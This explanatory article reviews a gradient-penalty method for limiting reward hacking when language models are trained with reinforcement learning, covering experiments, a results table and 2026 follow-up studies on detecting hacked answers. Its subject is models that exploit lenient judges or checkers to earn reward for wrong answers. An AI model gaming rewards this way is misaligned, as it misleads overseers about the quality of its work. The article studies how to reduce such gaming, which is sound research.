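Language models don't fit the assumptions well. They choose words from a fixed list, and the distance between two texts is hard to define. In maths, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a perfectly accurate reward rule can give very different rewards to nearly identical texts. Under the argument, that would be a sign of an inaccurate proxy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but concede that the true reward in reasoning tasks may not be smooth.

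### Gradient norm and reward accuracy during training

To test the link, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia, a 1-billion-weight model, to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so they could measure the accuracy of the proxy throughout training. They measured sharpness as the largest fall in reward among 32 random changes to the weights. Each time they reset the KL penalty, as described below, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss all fell.

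This is a correlation over time within one run, and the stage of training affects all three quantities. The Bradley–Terry loss also depends on which answers the model writes. A pair of equally good answers has an expected loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 even with a perfect reward model, while a pair with a clear winner can have a loss near zero. The loss can therefore fall because the answers differ more in quality.

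In the maths runs with a judge, the gradient norm rose as reward hacking began. This could happen whenever a model switches to a higher-scoring answer, whether or not that answer is a hack. If a model has two possible answers whose rewards differ by ΔR, and gives the higher-scoring one with probability p, the slope of the expected reward J with respect to the log-odds of that answer is p(1 − p)ΔR. This slope is largest at p = 1/2, halfway through the switch, and close to zero before and after. A large gradient may therefore show that behaviour is changing, and a model that has finished learning to hack can have a small one.

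### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea without an explicit gradient penalty. They kept the KL penalty but replaced its reference model with the current model, usually every 200 steps. On the summarisation task, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for Pythia 1B, from 68.5 to 76.4 per cent for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent for Qwen 0.5B. It barely changed for Qwen 1.5B, from 82.5 to 82.0 per cent.

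Resets do more than weaken the KL penalty. Under a KL penalty of strength b, the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/b), where R is the answer's reward. Repeating this k times gives the same result as a single penalty of strength b/k. But neither a weaker penalty nor one that weakened on the same schedule matched the resets, so the path of training must matter.

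They attribute the difference to the implicit gradient penalty of ordinary gradient descent, because the gradient norm keeps falling after the reward levels off. But the gradient norm would fall in any training run that converges, and they didn't isolate the effect of the implicit penalty. They also trained with Adam, to which the standard formula for that penalty doesn't directly apply. In an appendix they offer a simpler explanation, that the reset penalty keeps the model close to the good region it has just found.

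### The explicit penalty

The explicit method mixes two gradients in the same way as the penalty of Zhao, Zhang and Hu. If g is the gradient of −J at w, and g′ is its gradient at w + εg, where the proxy reward is lower, the update at w uses

g + (γ/ε)(g′ − g)

Ackermann and colleagues use ε = 0.001 and move only the weights in the transformer blocks. In the maths runs γ equals ε, so the update is g′ and the method is SAM with an uphill move proportional to the gradient.

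The second gradient adds little to the running time because generating answers takes most of it. On the MATH dataset, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with the penalty and 0.06 without it. The added time is small only because the method reuses the answers sampled at w. Sampling new ones at w + εg would nearly double the running time.

Reusing the answers also changes what the method penalises. As the weights move, the probabilities of the sampled answers change, which affects the true gradient of J. Reuse without a correction omits this effect and keeps only the curvature of each answer's log-probability. In the two-answer model, this curvature is −p(1 − p) for both answers. The rewards relative to the group average sum to zero, so the contributions cancel, g′ equals g and the penalty has no effect, although ‖∇J‖ is not zero. The cancellation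 is incomplete for long texts, so the method has some effect there, but it differs from the penalty on ‖∇J‖² that the theory describes. When Ackermann and colleagues corrected for the changed probabilities on the summarisation task, the best win rate was 54.6 per cent, compared with 58.4 with plain reuse, from one run per setting.

The table shows the main results in per cent. The first three rows give the share of answers to general instructions that beat a reference answer, and the remaining rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All the models are from the Qwen 2.5 family.

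| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | KL with resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

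The gradient penalty came first in every row. Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain its lead at 3B, where they tried one strength for it and two for the KL penalty. They ran the second row three times with new starting models and reward models, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The gradient penalty lost to the resets in the run with the most accurate reward model, which presumably had fewer errors to exploit. They tuned neither the KL penalty nor the gradient penalty for the maths runs, so the KL results there may be too low.

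The biggest gains came with the judge, where hacking was most severe. The gains with rule-based rewards are harder to attribute to reduced hacking. On GSM8K, correct answers earned up to 2 points and correct formatting up to 3, and the penalised model earned slightly less for formatting and more for correctness. On MATH, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 54.8 to 57.6 per cent. On the hardest fifth of questions, accuracy without the penalty peaked early at 15.2 per cent and ended at 14.3, while with the penalty it reached 16.2. Ackermann and colleagues describe the decline as a focus on easy questions, but the correctness rule is accurate, so an ordinary generalisation gap or unstable training could produce the same pattern.

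Summarisation is the exception, as the best reported figure for the explicit penalty on Pythia 1B is 58.4 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for the KL penalty and 78.1 per cent for resets. The 58.4 per cent figure comes from a small side experiment that may have used different settings.

### Replies and related tests in 2026

No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest test is *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026), which added a SAM step to every fifth or tenth update of a maths run with rule-based rewards. Random noise in the weights then raised the loss by 0.06 instead of 0.44, so the loss was much flatter around the trained weights. Averaged over five maths tests, the model's accuracy on a single attempt went from 15.6 to 15.2 per cent. The share of problems that it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8 to 67.3 per cent, with confidence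 intervals of about 3 points on each figure. Greater flatness therefore went with more varied answers but not with better accuracy on a single attempt. In the paper's theory, the benefit comes from the changing probabilities of the sampled answers, which Ackermann and colleagues' implementation leaves out.

Another paper supports their criticism of the KL penalty. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. At the optimum under a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep the odds they had in the starting model, so the penalty preserves the starting model's share of wrong answers among the accepted ones. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt, a strong KL penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent, because ordinary training suppressed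 those answers. They didn't test a gradient penalty.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) detects hacked answers from the direction of each answer's gradient, ignoring the gradient's norm. On logic and coding tasks, the method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was around 80 per cent. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) rewards answers for having small gradients and finds that the raw norm shrinks as answers get longer, so a model could earn reward just by writing more.

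The penalty also assumes that the reward model stays fixed, but many developers retrain it on the language model's latest answers. For that case, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) proposes a different penalty, which targets the policy's influence on the retrained reward model.

Moya and colleagues make the most general objection. Suppose that a checker accepts two kinds of answer and only one kind is correct. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients are the same whichever kind it is, so a method that uses only this information makes the same update in both cases. If the update lowers the probability of the wrong kind in one case, it lowers the probability of the right kind in the other. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no such method, including a gradient penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing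 correct answers. A gradient penalty can still help if the errors in real proxies tend to produce steep pairs. Assuming that the true reward is smooth doesn't guarantee this, because every steep pair is then an error but some errors may still be smooth. Moya and colleagues instead check some of the accepted answers for correctness, which gives the method more information.
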